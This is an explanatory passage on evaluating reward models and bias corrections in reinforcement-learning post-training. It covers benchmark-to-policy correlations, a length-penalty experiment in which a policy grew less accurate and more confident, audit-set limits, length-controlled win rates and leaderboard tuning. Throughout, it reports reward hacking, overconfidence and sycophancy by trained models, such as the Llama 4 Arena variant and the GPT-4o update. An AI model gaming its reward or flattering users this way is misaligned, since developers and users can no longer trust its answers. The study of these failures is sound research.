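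Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When this happens, Verma advises checking the reward's components and auditing the model's behaviour. Small evaluations can also mislead. One of Verma's rankings, based on 36 examples, changed when the evaluation grew to 500. If a model solves half of the problems, the standard error of its score is about 8 percentage points with 36 problems and 2 with 500, so a small test can easily miss the start of a decline.

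### Why accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is weak evidence

Developers often choose a reward model by testing how often it ranks labelled responses correctly. A high score is evidence only about responses like those in the test, and optimisation moves the policy towards different ones. In the earlier example of the non-existent drug, the reward model could be 99.8% accurate while misranking every pair that contains the bad response, yet the optimal policy at β = 1 almost always recommends the drug.

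*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests how well a benchmark predicts what happens when developers use a reward model. Its 1,865 prompts are mostly previously unreleased questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to score one correct response above three wrong ones, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best model tested averaged 84.1%.

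The first test used 113 reward models for best-of-16 sampling from an 8-billion-parameter SFT model. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the average score of the responses they selected on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual recall. That is a strong result, but the reward models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain.

Benchmark scores predicted PPO results much less accurately. When Malik and colleagues trained the same starting model with 17 of the reward models, the weakest gave poor results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced about equally good policies. Some top-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy. These had been trained from a different starting model than the policy, and lowering β from 0.05 to 0.0325 did not close the performance gap. PPO, unlike best-of-n, can move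 the policy towards responses that look nothing like the reward model's training data. Malik and colleagues reported the best intermediate checkpoint of each run, so their comparison does not show how far a policy deteriorated afterwards.

A benchmark can help a developer reject poor reward models, but it is a weak guide to choosing among good ones. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports that reward models with higher benchmark scores gave larger best-of-n gains in mathematics and code. But among top reward models, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between scores on the original RewardBench and the results of training. Lamparth and colleagues summarise a 2025 experiment by Xueru Wen and co-authors, who trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise and tested each one using each of the others as the ground truth. Benchmark accuracy had a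 rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-n results and 0.61 with PPO results, and reward models of similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies.

### A length penalty that made a model less accurate

Evaluation is even harder when a developer tests a correction to a known bias. For example, a reward model may give higher scores to long answers and to a confident tone. If the developer removes the reward for length, the policy may learn to sound more confident instead. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*.

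To look for it, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against an 8-billion-parameter reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, and subtracted a penalty for length:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{|y|}{100}$$

With λ = 8, shortening a response by 50 tokens adds 4 points. The team trained models with λ = 0, 4 and 8, using four random seeds for each value. Every run lasted 600 steps, with β = 0.02. The team then tested the models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and open questions from TriviaQA. For each open question, the model also stated how likely its answer was to be correct.

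| | Original model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (%) | 60 | 61 | 61 | 62 |
| Open-question accuracy (%) | 56 | 56 | 52 | 41 |
| Average stated confidence (%) | 81 | 80 | 82 | 84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one (%) | 71 | 72 | 71 | 65 |

The penalty shortened responses as intended and did not affect multiple-choice accuracy. At λ = 8, however, the models answered far fewer open questions correctly and stated slightly higher confidence. Training without the penalty caused neither change, so the penalty was responsible. The 95% interval for open-question accuracy at λ = 8 is wide, from 29% to 52%, and the shifts at λ = 4 were at or near the threshold of statistical significance. The models did not become significantly more likely to abandon an answer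 when a user pushed back.

The team's training logs covered length, reward, KL divergence, loss and gradient size, none of which measures factual accuracy. A developer who looked only at these and at MMLU would have concluded that the penalty had worked.

Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty encourages the policy to drop its hedges, because hedging uses tokens and reward models tend to score confident answers higher. They did not test this directly, and their figures allow other explanations. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points without the penalty and by 43 points at λ = 8. Of the extra 19 points, 15 came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. The penalty may have damaged factual recall for reasons that had little to do with tone. The experiment also used only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

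### Why a fixed audit set cannot settle the question

Developers normally test a corrected reward model on a fixed *audit set* of responses, for instance by checking that its scores no longer rise with length. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no metric computed from such a set can in general distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the developer knows the true quality of every response in it.

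The proof describes each response by three numbers, which we can think of as its length, confidence and accuracy. True quality equals accuracy. The reward model adds all three numbers, and the correction removes length from the sum. In the audit set, the three numbers are independent and normally distributed. In the reference model's responses, they are also normally distributed but may be correlated.

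Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy shifts the average of each feature in proportion to that feature's covariance with the reward. Removing length from the reward therefore changes the average of feature $j$ by

$$\Delta_j = -\frac{\Sigma_{1j}}{\beta}$$

where $\Sigma_{1j}$ is the covariance between length and feature $j$ in the reference model's responses. With variances of 1 and β = 1, average length always falls by 1. The other effects depend on the reference model:

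| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful correction |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit set, both versions of the reward model and the true quality of every audited response are identical in all four cases. Any score computed from them, such as ranking accuracy or the correlation between reward and length, must be identical too. Adding more responses or features to the audit set does not help. (The original proof uses a correlation of +0.5 between length and confidence, so confidence falls instead of rising. The paper's definition of substitution counts a change in either direction, and the proof works with both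 signs.)

The theorem treats each response as a single turn and assumes training reaches the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective. Rewards and features must be bounded on the reference model's responses. The proof ensures this by cutting off the reference model's normal distributions at a large value. Each feature must also be able to vary while the others stay fixed.

The proof also depends on the audit set coming from somewhere other than the reference model. If the reference model wrote the audited responses and the developer knows β, the developer can estimate how the optimal policy would behave by weighting each response by $e^{r/\beta}$. This estimate is unreliable if the optimal policy concentrates on responses the reference model rarely writes. Even under the theorem, audit scores can predict results on average, as the correlations for best-of-n and PPO show, but they cannot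 certify a particular correction.

### Testing the optimised policy's own responses

A developer can get the missing information by optimising one policy against the original reward model and another against the corrected one, then comparing their outputs. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the developer can tell the four outcomes apart by measuring the change in average true quality and the change in each unwanted feature that the correction did not target. This follows almost directly from how they define the outcomes. The difficulty is practical, because the developer needs a trustworthy measure of quality and a list of features to track.

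The comparison can rule out substitution only among the listed features. Because it uses averages, it would also miss a policy that became more confident on half of the prompts and less confident on the other half. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and testing with at least two reference models from different families. Best-of-n or a short reinforcement-learning run is enough to produce the responses.

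They also reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning and found that none reported enough evidence to establish success. Five produced policies with lower true quality in at least one setting, two of them in the team's own retests. Another 12 reported that the trained policy improved, but not what happened to other unwanted features. The remaining 13 did not measure the change in the policy's true quality. Many of these methods may still work well, since a lack of evidence does not show that they failed.

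In one retest, the team used a method by Zeyu Huang and co-authors that fits a smooth curve to reward as a function of length and subtracts it. Averaged over five reward models, the strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04 when the team pooled responses to different prompts. But best-of-n chooses among responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the average strength rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. Three reward models that had scored longer answers higher now scored shorter ones higher. With one of the five reward models, best-of-n accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 points. A different method, which Lamparth had helped to develop, reduced the correlation within prompts and improved length-controlled win rates for four of the five reward models.

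### Length-controlled win rates

A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers a model's answer to a baseline's. Judges tend to prefer longer answers, so a model can raise its win rate by writing more. In April 2024, for example, a 7-billion-parameter model appeared to beat GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a result that Lambert says did not hold up in real use. AlpacaEval and another chat benchmark, WildBench, added corrections for length.

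AlpacaEval's correction, by Yann Dubois and co-authors, fits a statistical model to the judge's choices. In simplified form,

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(a + b\,\Delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $b$ is the judge's taste for length and $a$ is the model's advantage at equal length. The length-controlled win rate is the prediction with $\Delta$ set to zero, or $\sigma(a)$. Suppose a model wins 70% of its comparisons, which corresponds to $a + b\Delta = 0.85$, and length contributes 0.5 of that. The length-controlled win rate is then $\sigma(0.35)$, or 59%. (The full version also adjusts for how hard each prompt is.)

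Length-controlled win rates correct for the judge's preference for longer answers, but not for other preferences, such as for headings or a confident tone. Like length corrections to a reward model, they can also remove credit that longer answers deserve. Their advantage is that they use the trained policy's own answers, but a single number does not show which other features of those answers have changed.

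The score also depends on the judge model. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues replaced AlpacaEval's original judge, GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4.1, which they considered more reliable and which cut inference costs by about 90%. The two judges may favour different kinds of response, so their scores are not directly comparable.

### Choosing a checkpoint is optimisation too

Picking the checkpoint with the highest benchmark score works like best-of-n sampling, with checkpoints in place of responses. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and each score has a standard error of 1 point. The highest score will then be about 1.5 points too high on average. If the benchmark favours a habit such as chattiness, the selected checkpoint will tend to have more of it. Choosing among ten checkpoints leaves far less room for exploitation than thousands of gradient steps, but a team makes such choices at every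 stage and for every new recipe.

For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute combined the average benchmark score with an analysis of response length and hands-on testing. According to Lambert, it released a checkpoint with higher mathematics, code and reasoning scores rather than one that did best on chat benchmarks graded by language models. Length analysis helps to catch answers that score well because they are long, and hands-on testing can reveal faults that no benchmark covers. However, the staff's own tastes are also a proxy, and a few people can try only a small number of prompts. Even so, testers' impressions can be the only warning, as when some testers felt uneasy about the sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI went on to release.

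Public leaderboards encourage developers to optimise harder for the score. When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised second place on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes on their answers. Lambert explains that the entry was an experimental version tuned to appeal to the site's voters, and that it gave long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji. The version Meta released ranked far lower, and the site changed its policies.

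Developers may also over-optimise reward models for the benchmarks used to evaluate them. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the old and new versions of RewardBench agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for the ones Malik's team had trained. This may be because other developers had tuned their models to the old version.

A partial remedy is to keep some tests out of development. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on an earlier Allen Institute model, describes a suite of tasks that the team never used for development decisions. Gains on the development tasks largely carried over to this suite, and the report urges other developers to declare which tasks they held out. In *Credit Where It Matters* (2026), a paper on training agents to use a command-line terminal, the team similarly chose each method's checkpoint by its success on validation tasks and reserved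 Terminal-Bench for the final results. Because this method could select a checkpoint from before a run deteriorated, the paper examines training stability separately, using the complete training curves.

Held-out tasks protect against tuning to particular questions, but not against a bias that all the tests share, such as a common judge's preference for long answers. Once a team changes its training recipe in response to the results, the held-out suite is also no longer independent and becomes another development benchmark.
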